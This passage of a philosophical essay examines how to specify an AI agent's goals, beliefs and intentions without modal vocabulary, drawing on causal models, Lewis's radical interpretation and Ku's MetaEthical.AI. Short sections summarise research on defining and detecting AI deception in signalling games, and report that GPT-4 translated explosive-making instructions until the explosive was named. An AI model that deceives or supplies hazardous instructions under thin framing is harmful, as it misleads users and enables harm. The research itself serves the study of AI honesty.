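| GOAL | a sentence in the goal base | no | for each goal separately, unless she already believes them |
| dMARS in Z | a data structure built from a formula | no | no |

The specification of dMARS therefore avoids the side-effect problem without a modal operator or a set of possible worlds. A programmer can learn from it exactly how the agent handles its goals, but less about what the goals mean. An agent treats "achieve φ" as done when φ matches its beliefs, even if those beliefs are false. Proving that the agent's goals satisfy general principles requires connecting the specification to a logic of goals, a connection that d'Inverno and colleagues left for future work.

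### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect is a test case for whether the difference between intended and foreseen effects matters beyond how we describe agents. According to this ethical principle, an act that does both good and harm can be permissible if the good sufficiently outweighs the harm, the agent doesn't intend the harm, and the harm isn't a means to the good. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used their cognitive event calculus to write the doctrine as conditions that a program can check. They note that people's judgments about such cases tend to follow it.

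In both of their trolley cases, a trolley will kill two people unless the agent acts. In one case the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the other the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley, which kills him but stops it. Their utility function subtracts 1 for each death, and one person dies either way, so it doesn't distinguish switching from pushing. The program permits switching but not pushing, and the cases differ only on the condition about means.

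To check that condition, the program removes every formula that mentions the person harmed and tests whether the good effect still happens. Without the third person, switching the trolley still saves the two people, but in the pushing case there is nobody to push, so the two die. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write "is a means to" as a modal operator, but it could equally well be a predicate of formulas, because they define it by comparing what follows from a set of formulas with what follows from a smaller set. They acknowledge that the test is imperfect, especially when the good and bad effects involve the same objects.

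A designer could keep the ranking by making the outcomes more detailed. "Two people survive because a third was pushed" could have a lower utility than "Two people survive and a third dies on the side track". A utility function over such outcomes can forbid pushing and permit switching, so double effect only refutes rankings of end results that leave out how the results came about. The designer has to put the "because" into the outcomes, and "because" creates one of the intensional contexts described earlier that have nothing to do with minds.

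Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that a checker needs information about a system's intentions as well as its utilities. They imagine two self-driving cars with the same utility function and the same available actions. Each has to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One car only wants to spare the person, but the other has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Under the doctrine of double effect, only the first car acts permissibly.

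The example is less decisive than it looks. A car that likes killing dogs would presumably also swerve toward a dog on an empty road, while the other car would not. If so, the cars rank some outcomes differently, and utility functions that represented their preferences would distinguish them. The function in the example measures how good outcomes are, which may not match what either car prefers. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also argue that most people don't intend to win a million dollars, despite its high utility, because their chances are too low, but expected utility already takes those chances into account.

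A better case involves two agents with the same preferences and beliefs. Suppose two patients both value a filled tooth and a chat with the dentist, and would go for either one alone. One goes for the filling and the other for the chat, though each is glad of both. Their utility functions are identical, so if both maximize expected utility, they will make the same choices in every situation. Someone who thinks goals are only patterns of preference will say the patients have the same goals. A designer who thinks their goals differ can find the difference in how they reached their decisions. In dMARS, for instance, a toothache might have triggered one patient's plan and loneliness the other's.

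We can state this difference in Z, although it goes beyond any ranking of what happens to the patients. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest a similar approach for a planning program, which has an explicit goal and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects. One effect is a means to a later effect if it is a precondition of any action that comes before the later effect in the plan. This definition is extensional but too broad. Suppose the patient plans to lock her front door and then call a taxi. The door must be shut before she can lock it, so the definition counts the shut door as a means to the taxi's arrival. To exclude it, we have to ask whether the taxi would have come if the door had been open.

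## Do causal models avoid modal vocabulary?

The patient shut her door, so the question of whether the taxi would have come if the door had been open is about something that did not happen. Specifications of agents often raise such questions. Carnap's robot had an intension because of how it would answer cards that nobody inserts, and Quine explained some reports of belief as reports of what a person would assent to if asked. A designer who replaces "believes" with a description of behavior may therefore still need the word "would".

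"Would" fails the substitution test for sentences. Suppose a working lamp is off. The conditional "If someone had pressed the switch, the lamp would have lit up" is true. "The lamp lit up" and "The house burned down" are both false, but replacing the first with the second makes the conditional false. Logicians call such conditionals subjunctive or counterfactual. Computer scientists and social scientists now often calculate with them using structural causal models, which consist only of variables and functions.

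### Soluble sugar

Quine kept subjunctive conditionals out of his strictest notation because their truth depends on what the speaker holds fixed. In an example he adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, a speaker who holds modern weapons fixed can defend saying that if Caesar were in command, he would drop atom bombs, while one who holds Caesar's own weapons fixed can defend saying that he would rely on catapults. Quine thought that we judge such a conditional by pretending to believe the "if" clause and seeing how convincing we then find the rest, much as we report a belief by imagining ourselves in the believer's place.

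The word "soluble" looks like a subjunctive conditional in disguise, because a dry lump of sugar is soluble if it would dissolve in water. Quine kept this word, since chemistry settles what to hold fixed. To call the lump soluble is to say that it has the same kind of structure as things that dissolve. With Mxy for "x and y are alike in molecular structure", his paraphrase of "x is soluble" was:

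∃y(Mxy ∧ y dissolves)

The verb has no tense, so y may dissolve at any time. People called things soluble before they knew any chemistry, but Quine thought they already believed that some hidden trait explained the dissolving.

He accepted disposition words one at a time and rejected any general construction that turns verbs into dispositions. He allowed that readiness to assent to a sentence could count as a disposition, with "some subtle neural condition" as the hidden trait. He conceded that people need subjunctive conditionals in the laboratory and to teach words like "soluble", but saw no need for them in the finished theory.

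The paraphrase works for sugar because a lot of sugar has dissolved. Suppose a designer wants to specify that a new robot would stop if its operator pressed the red button, but nobody ever presses the button on a robot with this structure. No such robot ever stops in response to the button, so a formula like Quine's is false even if the robot would have stopped. The designer could introduce "stops if pressed" as an undefined predicate, which Quine allowed. But the specification would then need a separate predicate for every situation of interest, with axioms to connect them.

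### A robot, a switch and a lamp

Causal models provide a general construction of the kind Quine did without. Their exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Each endogenous variable has a function that gives its value from the values of other variables. For a robot that lights a room at night, let N be 1 if it is night and 0 otherwise, and let P be 1 if the power is on. These two variables are exogenous. The others have functions:

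- D = N (the robot decides to turn the lamp on if it is night)
- S = D (the switch is on if the robot has decided to turn the lamp on)
- L = min(S, P) (the lamp is lit if the switch and the power are both on)

On a night when the power is on, D, S and L are all 1.

An intervention replaces a variable's function, usually with a constant. To find out whether the lamp would have been lit if the switch had been off, we replace S = D with S = 0 and leave everything else alone:

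1. N = 1 and P = 1, as before.
2. D = N = 1.
3. S = 0, by the intervention.
4. L = min(0, 1) = 0.

The lamp would have been dark, although the robot would still have decided to turn it on. If we instead set L to 0, as if someone had removed the bulb, S stays at 1, because L does not appear in the function for S. The model thus represents the lamp as depending on the switch, not the reverse. It also avoids the trouble with Caesar, because the designer has settled in advance that we hold fixed the exogenous values and every function except the one we replace.

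### Closest worlds

David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker had explained the same counterfactual conditionals with possible worlds. On Lewis's account, "If A were true, B would be true" holds at a world if B is true at all the closest worlds where A is true. His account needs an ordering of worlds by closeness, whereas a causal model needs functions.

In 1998 David Galles and Judea Pearl claimed that causal models without feedback put no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond Lewis's. Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, found this true only in a limited sense. A model has no feedback if we can list its variables so that none affects an earlier one, as with D, S and L. Halpern proved that these models validate the same formulas as a special class of Lewis's structures. If we allow feedback but still require exactly one solution after every intervention, we get a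 slightly larger class of causal models. This class validates some formulas that Lewis's structures do not, and vice versa.

Halpern's result covers only "if" clauses that list settings of variables. "If the switch or the power had been off" does not tell us which to change. In 2012 the philosopher R. A. Briggs extended causal models to such clauses by considering each way of making the clause true. The extension has a surprising consequence, which we can see by comparing two "if" clauses:

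- If the switch had been off, ...
- If the switch had been off and the robot had decided to turn the lamp on, or the switch had been off and the robot had decided not to, ...

The clauses are logically equivalent, because the robot either decides to turn the lamp on or doesn't. We can complete both with "the robot would have decided to turn the lamp on". The upper conditional is then true, because we change only S. The lower one is false, because one way of making its clause true sets D to 0. On this account, counterfactuals are hyperintensional. In Lewis's theory, replacing a clause with a logically equivalent one never changes whether a counterfactual is true, and one counterfactual can contain another. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses this freedom by replacing structural functions with Lewis's structures.

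Halpern writes [S = 0](L = 0) for "if S were set to 0, L would be 0", and he describes [S = 0] as a modal operator. So the usual language for describing causal models has a modal operator for every intervention. But the rule that interprets the operator is ordinary mathematics. The formula is true if L is 0 in the solution of the altered equations. A designer can state that fact directly and leave out the operator, just as one can replace □ with a quantifier over worlds.

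### A mouse on ice

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, used causal models to define agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75. Otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, and the mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

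0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. Suppose the experimenters raise the probability that the cheese is on the left to 0.9 and run enough trials for the mouse to learn this. Going left is then the better choice, and an agent would switch to it.

To make this exact, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism of D is the mouse's rule for choosing, and the mechanism of U reflects where the cheese tends to be. D is a decision and U is its goal if two conditions hold:

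- The mechanism of D responds to changes in the mechanism of U, even after interventions have stopped U from affecting anything else.
- This response disappears if interventions stop D from affecting anything.

The upper condition separates what the mouse values for its own sake from what it values as a means. The mouse also adapts to changes in the ice, but it stops if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so it values its position only as a means. The lower condition ensures that the mouse adapts because of what its choice brings about.

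A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat isn't an agent either, because it would go on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. For the same reason, the definition usually counts the process of training a program with rewards as an agent, but not the finished program if it can no longer learn.

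### Belief as readiness to respond

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined belief in a similar spirit in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarize the definition in two conditions. An agent believes φ if:

- it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and
- it would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

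They apply it to a game between two armies. The defending army is strong with probability 0.9 and knows its own strength, but the other army sees only whether it defends or retreats. The defending army gets 2 points if the other army does not attack, plus 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The other army wants to attack only a weak opponent. In one equilibrium, the defending army always defends and the other army attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak army therefore gets 2 points by defending but would get only 1 by retreating.

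When a weak army defends, the other army falsely believes that the defender is strong. It holds back, as it would if it had seen that the defender was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the defender was weak. It may know there is a 10% chance that the defender is weak, so "believes" here describes what it acts on, which need not be a certainty. Sahbane and colleagues built a program that checks every possible case in two such games for deception, defined in terms of belief and intention. With this check, the program learned the best honest strategy in both games.

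The definition leaves some beliefs out. A program that stores Mike's telephone number has no belief about it unless the model includes a decision that depends on the number, such as whom to call or how to answer a question. The definition also can't attribute belief in one formula without attributing belief in every logically equivalent one, because observing that one is true amounts to observing that the other is. It therefore can't describe a program that believes 2 + 2 = 4 but has no opinion yet on whether N is prime.

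### Intention and the dentist

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention with which an agent acts. In its example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

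Formally, compare the agent's actual policy π with an alternative π′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent intends the outcomes in a set Y if:

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with the outcomes in Y held as they are under π)

and no smaller set would do. The full definition also lets us hold an outcome fixed in some circumstances and not in others.

This gives a good answer about the patient who expects her filling to hurt. Going to the dentist has a utility of 5 for her. Assume that the drilling causes the pain, and consider what staying at home would be worth if we guaranteed some of the outcomes of going:

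| Guaranteed if she stays at home | Utility of staying at home | At least as good as going? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | no |
| pain | −3 | no |
| filling | 8 | yes |
| filling and pain | 5 | yes, but a smaller set is enough |

Under the causal definition, a dental patient intends the filling and not the pain, even if she is certain that they come together. Cohen and Levesque's definition doesn't give this result when she is certain. But the causal definition doesn't distinguish a patient who goes for the filling from one who goes for the chat with the dentist. Each would still go if we guaranteed only the filling or only the chat. The smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would keep either patient home therefore contains both, so under the definition each patient intends both the filling and the chat.

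Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition of intention that mentions neither beliefs nor utilities. An agent intends a set of outcomes if guaranteeing them would change its policy and, as before, no smaller set would be enough. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by it.

They applied the behavioral version to CoinRun, a video game in which players collect a coin. Researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the right-hand end, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running there.

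Language models are harder to test. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when Ward and colleagues asked it to, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have recognized this from the start but given more weight to avoiding harm once the explosive was mentioned explicitly. In either case, the added sentence changed more than the one outcome it was supposed to guarantee.

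### Louis and his uncle

The first explanation of GPT-4's behavior resembles an old example about a man named Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Ward and colleagues deny that Louis killed his uncle intentionally.

They represent this with two models. In the model of the actual situation, a single variable records whether the man dies. The model of Louis's beliefs has one variable for his uncle's death and another for the pedestrian's. The uncle is the pedestrian, but we can't substitute one variable for the other because they are distinct. McCarthy used two concepts of one number in the same way. The specification is extensional because the designer has put the difference between the descriptions into the list of variables.

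Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, show how to recover an agent's causal model from its preferences among interventions. Suppose that on a given night our robot doesn't care whether we only turn on the switch or also make sure that the lamp is lit. Then it takes turning on the switch to be enough to light the lamp. If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, they determine functions, probabilities and utilities for which the agent always prefers the intervention with the higher expected utility. But the agent may never face most of these choices, so a complete list of its preferences has to include what it would choose if it did.

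### Two models with the same history

Formally, nothing in the lamp model is modal. Its functions are sets of input-output pairs, and replacing one of them gives another model. We can write S × P instead of min(S, P) because they are the same function when the variables are 0 or 1. We can't write the constant 1 instead, even though min(S, P) equals 1 tonight, because a function, like one of Carnap's intensions, also assigns values in cases that never occur.

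The difficulty arises when someone asks whether the model is right about an actual lamp. Consider a rival model in which the robot lights the lamp by radio and also moves a switch that isn't connected to anything. It has the same functions except that L = min(D, P). With the power on, the two models give these results:

| Case | D | S | L in the original model | L in the rival model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
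| Day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Night | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Night, with someone holding the switch off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If nobody ever holds the switch off, both models fit all the values the variables ever take, so calling the original right is a claim about what the lamp would do in the bottom row. Kenton and colleagues make the related demand that modelers be clear about how to measure and intervene on each variable. They also acknowledge that what counts as a goal depends on which variables we include. If we leave the cheese out of the model, the mouse's position becomes its goal.

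Quine could reply that an electrician can open the wall and see whether the wire runs through the switch. "Has its wire running through the switch" is a structural predicate like "soluble", and it contains no "would". This is a good reply for lamps, but for agents we must also ask whether anyone could inspect a brain in the same way. Even with a lamp, the electrician relies on a theory of circuits and must apply it to what would happen if someone opened a switch that nobody has opened.

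### Bridges and pendulums

*Modal science* (Williamson 2016) argues that natural science already studies possibility and necessity, because scientists apply theories to unrealized cases all the time. Suppose we set a variable X to 1 and then observe that a variable Y is 0. This doesn't show that Y is 0 because X is 1. We have much better evidence for that if a well-confirmed theory implies that Y = 1 − X, because we can then conclude that Y would not have been 0 if X had not been 1. The truth-functional conditional "If X is not 1, then Y is not 0" can't replace this counterfactual, because it is true whenever X is 1, whatever the theory implies.

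We can often avoid "would" when we plan ahead. An engineer considering a bridge can ask what will happen if she builds it. But to learn from a bridge that has collapsed, she has to ask whether it would have stood with a different design. Similarly, a tester can hold the robot's switch off tonight and see what happens, but an investigator who asks whether the robot would have stopped yesterday can't run that test.

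Williamson also argues that using a theory in this way commits us to necessity. Suppose that whenever a theory implies the truth-functional conditional "If A, then B", it supports "If A were true, B would be true". Then:

1. Let the theory imply A.
2. It also implies "If not A, then A", because a truth-functional conditional is true whenever its second part is.
3. So it supports "If A were false, A would be true".
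4. That can be true only if A could not have been false.
5. So the theory supports "Necessarily A".

For a theory in physics, he restricts the starting assumption to cases that the laws of nature allow, and he then concludes that the laws make A necessary.

His main evidence is the theory of dynamical systems, which scientists apply to pendulums, weather and populations of predators and prey. Such a system has a set of states and, for each length of time t, a function fₜ that takes a state to the state t later. The functions must fit together, so that waiting for one period and then another is the same as waiting for their sum:

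fₜ(fᵤ(s)) = fₜ₊ᵤ(s)

This is ordinary mathematics, but physicists who apply it to a pendulum take the set to contain every state the pendulum could be in, including many it will never reach. They can't keep only the states it actually passes through, because their explanations rely on the geometry of the whole set. Williamson adds that if no state occurs twice, even a complete record of a system's history isn't enough to tell whether the system is deterministic, because that depends on whether another possible history shares a state with the actual one and then diverges from it.

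Quine could accept most of this, since he had already allowed subjunctive conditionals in the laboratory. The philosopher Ted Sider, whom Williamson quotes, similarly holds that "modality is unneeded for the most fundamental inquiries". Williamson answers that the success of a theory's applications is also evidence for the modal claims they rely on. This makes it hard to dismiss "would" as unscientific, but it gives less support to the view that a specification has to contain modal operators. Williamson introduces operators for "in every state" and "at some future state", but he defines them by quantifying over the states and times of a dynamical system, so a designer could use the quantifiers instead.

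The possibilities that physicists study, which Williamson calls objective, also differ from beliefs. He holds that they never depend on which of two names we use for a thing. If Louis's uncle could have survived the accident, so could the pedestrian, because they are the same man. Facts about objective possibility therefore can't distinguish what Louis wanted to do to his uncle from what he wanted to do to the pedestrian, and the designer still needs two variables for one man.

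## Can beliefs and goals be identified from physical facts alone?

We could give Louis two variables for one man because we already knew what he believed. Someone with only a complete physical description of Louis would have to work out from it that he didn't recognize his uncle. If there is a rule for doing this that doesn't contain "believes" or "wants", we can define belief and desire in other terms. Quine, who accepted Brentano's thesis, thought there was no such definition, because every attempt to explain one of these words uses another. David Lewis agreed that the words depend on each other, and proposed to define them all at once.

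### A murder in a country house

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains his method with a detective who tells a group of listeners how Mr. Body died. In the detective's story, X, Y and Z conspired to murder him. Y set a time bomb, X gave Z a lead pipe, and X fired three shots as the bomb went off. The listeners have never heard these names before, but they can follow the story because X is whoever did what the detective says X did. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard are the only three people who fit the story, they are X, Y and Z.

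Let T(X, Y, Z) be the whole story, written as one long sentence. If we replace the three names with variables, all the remaining words are ones that the listeners already understood. This gives a definition:

X, Y and Z = the only x, y and z such that T(x, y, z)

The definition is not circular, although each person's role involves the other two.

For mental terms, the story consists of common knowledge about what typically causes what. A toy version with one belief, B, and one desire, D, might be:

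- Seeing rain typically causes people to be in B.
- Getting soaked typically causes people to be in D.
- Being in B and D together typically causes people to take an umbrella.

We can now define B, the belief that it is raining, and D, the desire to stay dry, as the only pair of states, x and y, that are related in these ways to rain, soakings and umbrellas. The definition doesn't use the words "believes" or "wants", and neuroscientists could discover which brain states fit it. Lewis's full version would use everything people commonly know about the mind, but would require only most of it to be true. He offered it as a working hypothesis about what mental words mean, and had not tested it.

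There are too many beliefs to name each one separately, so Lewis treated belief as a relation between people and propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers. Elliott explains this comparison in *Radical Misinterpretation*, a defense of Lewis. We assign numbers to hot objects because the relations among the numbers match the relations among the temperatures, not because the objects represent numbers. Similarly, we assign propositions to brain states to keep track of their causes and effects, and the brain need not contain anything like a sentence. The theory therefore still uses propositions, which Lewis builds from possible worlds.

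Lewis's definition is a good answer to the charge that mental words can only explain one another, provided that just one set of states fits it. But that doesn't make it extensional. The words Lewis assumed his listeners already understood could include "because", which he called an intensional connective, and "it is a law that". His definition replaces mental vocabulary with causal vocabulary. A designer can represent the causes with a causal model, but still has to say what makes the model right about cases that never occur.

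### Interpreting Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) applied the idea to another man called Karl. Suppose we know everything about Karl as a physical system, including his history, how his particles move, and which physical facts depend causally or counterfactually on which others. We want to know what he believes and desires, and what his sentences mean. Lewis was not advising investigators on how to find out. He was asking how far the physical facts settle the matter. He assumed that two people who were exactly alike physically could not differ in their beliefs, and he proposed six constraints on an interpretation:

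- Charity: Karl believes and desires roughly what we would in his place, given his evidence and training.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for how his body moves, so that what he does has the highest expected utility for him.
- Truthfulness: he and the people he talks to try to speak truthfully. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he wants to avoid saying it when there is no lion, and he believes there is one when he hears it.
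- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- Manifestation: the sentences he is disposed to say normally express what he believes.
- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, using charity and rationalization and treating Karl's speech as just more behavior. He would then use those beliefs and desires to work out what Karl's sentences mean, whereas Carnap's linguist started with the words.

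Lewis states the principle of charity in terms of what *we* believe and desire. Removing this mental vocabulary would require writing out our way of learning from evidence and our basic values as explicit formulas. Lewis knew that the standard was only our own opinion, and asked whether we would do better to use an opinion we don't hold.

Lewis later decided that he had concentrated too much on one person. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he gives the example of a mass-produced calculator. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state normally does in calculators of this model. It counts as the same thing in a defective calculator, even though it does something else there. Similarly, Karl may desire fame because he is in a state that has the usual causes and effects of that desire in other people but not in him.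 To interpret Karl, we therefore need facts about other people too.

The postscripts also distinguish Karl's beliefs from most ordinary reports of them. We can truly report that Pierre believes that London is pretty, but only because London is the city he has heard of as "Londres". If that city had been Bristol, the report would have been about Bristol, even if nothing in Pierre's head were different. Lewis's interpretation of Pierre includes only the belief that the city he has heard of as "Londres" is pretty.

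### Sun, rain and clouds

Lewis conceded that some questions about Karl might have no answer. This could happen if no interpretation satisfied all the constraints perfectly and several compromises were equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two quite different interpretations could both be perfect. To anyone who might prove otherwise, he replied that "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints". This makes his view hard to refute, because he could treat any counterexample as a reason to look for another constraint.

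Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue that rationalization gives an interpreter much less than Lewis hoped. Lewis suggested Jeffrey's decision theory as a way to spell it out. But in that theory, Karl's preferences don't separate his degrees of belief from the strengths of his desires. Suppose that tomorrow will be sunny, rainy or cloudy, and compare two interpretations of Karl:

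| | Probability in A | Utility in A | Probability in B | Utility in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.30 | 30 | 0.45 | 20 |
| Rain | 0.40 | −15 | 0.30 | −20 |
| Clouds | 0.30 | −10 | 0.25 | −12 |

In each row, multiplying the probability by the utility gives the same result in A as in B. Karl therefore ranks every piece of news about the weather in the same order under both interpretations, including news such as "It will be sunny or rainy". But in A he thinks rain is more likely than sun, and in B he thinks the reverse. A and B also give him the same preferences after he learns something, so waiting until then doesn't help us choose between them.

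Decision theorists have repaired this in several ways, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think an interpreter can use none of them. Savage's theory determines Karl's probabilities, but it requires him to rank acts that have the same outcome whether or not a meteorite kills everyone, and no such act is possible. James Joyce added a basic relation of being more confident in one proposition than in another, which we can't infer from Karl's choices. Richard Bradley added preferences between conditionals. Someone might prefer learning "if there is chicken for dinner, there will be white wine" to learning "if there is beef, there will be beer", but no choice between meals would reveal this.

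Elliott answers that critics of this kind have misunderstood Lewis. An interpretation must fit what people would do after receiving any evidence they might have received, as well as what they actually do. Karl can therefore fear clowns even if he never meets one. More importantly, Lewis expected causes and effects to leave the contents of beliefs badly underdetermined. He added "principles of humanity" about which beliefs and desires are reasonable for someone who has lived Karl's life. For example, nobody can intelligibly have a basic desire for a saucer of mud. If Karl has just heard a reliable forecast of rain, these principles favor A. This is a fair defense of Lewis, but it makes the choice between A and B depend on a standard of reasonableness that he only sketched.

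### A program that reads brains

June Ku, a programmer with a background in philosophy, tried to write out such a standard in full. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku 2019) introduces MetaEthical.AI, a goal function that would direct an AI toward what people would value after better reasoning. The function has to find those values in people's brains. Ku wrote it in setlX, a programming language based on set theory, rather than in the usual mathematical notation, partly because a compiler can check code for errors.

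The program takes as input a model of the world and a set of models of adult human brains. Ku assumes that both are complete down to the lowest level and that computing power is unlimited. According to Ku's outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, each input is a causal Markov model, from which the program can generate one of Judea Pearl's causal models. Nothing in the inputs is labeled as a belief or a value.

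The program begins by matching each brain with a decision algorithm, which has degrees of belief and preferences. A function f translates states of the brain into states of the algorithm. In simplified form, it has to satisfy:

f(next brain state) = next algorithm state after f(brain state)

Letting the brain run for a moment and then translating its state should give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. Ku calls this requirement isomorphism. For example, suppose f translates one brain state as "confident that it is night and wanting light" and the next state as "deciding to turn on the lamp". Then the algorithm must lead from that belief and desire to that decision.

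Many algorithms might pass this test under some translation, so Ku adds further criteria. The best algorithm gives a short description of how the brain's states cause one another, which Ku calls compression, and explains as much as possible. Its degrees of belief should also be coherent, and its decisions should serve its preferences. These last two criteria, coherence and rationality, are Ku's version of charity.

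The algorithm's symbols then need something to refer to. The simplest symbols stand for sense data, and each refers to its own occurrence. The program builds all other content from these by logic and causal structure, for instance "the cause of this and that sensory state". One critic objected that we can't tell what a thermostat is trying to do until we know whether its switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replied that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that a system refers to things outside itself if we can explain its reasoning better by attributing to it thoughts about the causes of those states. Like Carnap, Ku gives symbols intensions as well as referents.

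The program simulates all the ways a person's decision-making could continue, rather than simply adopting their present preferences. It gives more weight to continuations that are likely, that keep the person recognizably the same agent, and that do better by the person's own standards for what to value and how to decide. The result is a "rational utility function" for each brain. A social welfare function then combines these into a single goal for the AI.

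### What the extensional step discards

The program has to put two people's values in common terms before it can combine them, because each person's utility function is written in the symbols of that person's own brain. A comment in Ku's code describes the values at this stage as "understood extensionally", meaning that the program restates them in terms of the events in the world that the symbols refer to.

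Suppose Pierre would like a new park in the city he calls "Londres", with a utility of 5, but would hate one in the city he calls "London", with a utility of −5. He represents these as two outcomes, but they are the same event, because both names refer to one city. A utility function over events can give that event only one number, so the program loses the difference between Pierre's two attitudes. It would also lose the difference between what Louis wanted to do to his uncle and what he wanted to do to the pedestrian. A wish about something the world model leaves out, such as a ghost, would correspond to no event.

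Restating the function extensionally discards only the difference between two ways of thinking of the same event. The restated function can still distinguish a unicorn hunter from a griffin hunter, as long as the world model includes the possibility of each creature.

This may be an advantage for an AI that has to decide whether to build the park, since it can't build one in Londres without building one in London. The simulated continuations of Pierre may also have learned that the two cities are the same and revised their values before the program restates them. But anyone predicting how Pierre would vote on the park would need his original symbols.

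The restatement also depends on which events count as the same. One commenter pointed out that representing two outcomes as one changes how far apart people's rankings are, and so changes the compromise between them. Ku answered that the initial version takes the world's ontology as given, perhaps by an oracle or by a model that the AI has already inferred. Ku's program needs a rule for when two events are the same, like the rule Quine demanded for propositions, and Ku assumes that the program's input provides it.

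The same commenter asked how the AI would choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. As with Savage's cook, a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine the choice. Ku agreed and proposed defining people's preferences over lotteries as well as outcomes.

Others doubted that the program could ever be useful, and one expected it to include steps that nobody knows how to compute. Ku replied that the only uncomputable quantity was Kolmogorov complexity and that a finite approximation could replace it, but conceded that the rest might take "super-duper exponentially exponential" time. About 42% of the procedures had an automated test, and these were generally the easier ones. The program is therefore best read as a definition. It is much more explicit than Lewis's sketches, so anyone who disagrees with it can point to the line they would change.

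### Bad at getting what you want

A person who keeps missing appointments may want to attend them but forget, or may not want to attend them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that even complete knowledge of someone's behavior isn't enough to decide between such explanations.

Suppose an AI already knows a person's policy, π, which is what the person will do in every situation. The AI tries to explain π with a reward function R, which contains what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behavior and contains all the person's skills and biases. An explanation fits if p(R) = π. But for every reward function there is a planner that fits, such as one that produces π no matter what the person wants, so knowing π is not enough to identify what the person wants.

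The patient who goes to the dentist could therefore have any of these combinations of wants and planning:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| a filled tooth and no pain | fairly well, with ordinary human biases |
| an unfilled tooth and pain | so badly that she does the reverse of what a person with ordinary biases would do |
| nothing | her wants make no difference |
| to do exactly what she does | perfectly |
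| to do anything except what she does | as badly as possible |

All five predict the same behavior in every situation, so watching her longer can't help.

One would normally reject the strange explanations for being complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue that this doesn't work here:

1. From any explanation that fits, we can compute π by applying the planner to the reward function. So no explanation is much simpler than π.
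2. From π, a short program can construct any of the last three explanations in the table.
3. So these three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

Reversing both what the patient wants and how she plans takes only two changes of sign, so the explanation in which she wants pain is about as simple as the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the last three. It has to include details such as how much an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate, and why it has less influence on what they will pay for wine.

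The results depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest code, but that would build the answer into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. It can't learn these from behavior alone. People often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, so they must already share some such assumptions.

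Ku's program has more evidence, because it can examine the patient's brain as well as her behavior. If her brain compares a filled tooth with the pain, that process is left unexplained both by an algorithm with no goals and by one whose goal is to do exactly what she does. Charity would not help reject the second algorithm, and might even favor it, because it makes the patient perfectly rational. To reject it, Ku has to rely on isomorphism and compression.

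The reversed explanation relabels every utility in the algorithm as its negative and replaces "choose the highest" with "choose the lowest". The new algorithm matches the brain just as well and is hardly any longer, so isomorphism and compression can't exclude it. Charity can, because an agent that always chooses what it likes least is not rational.

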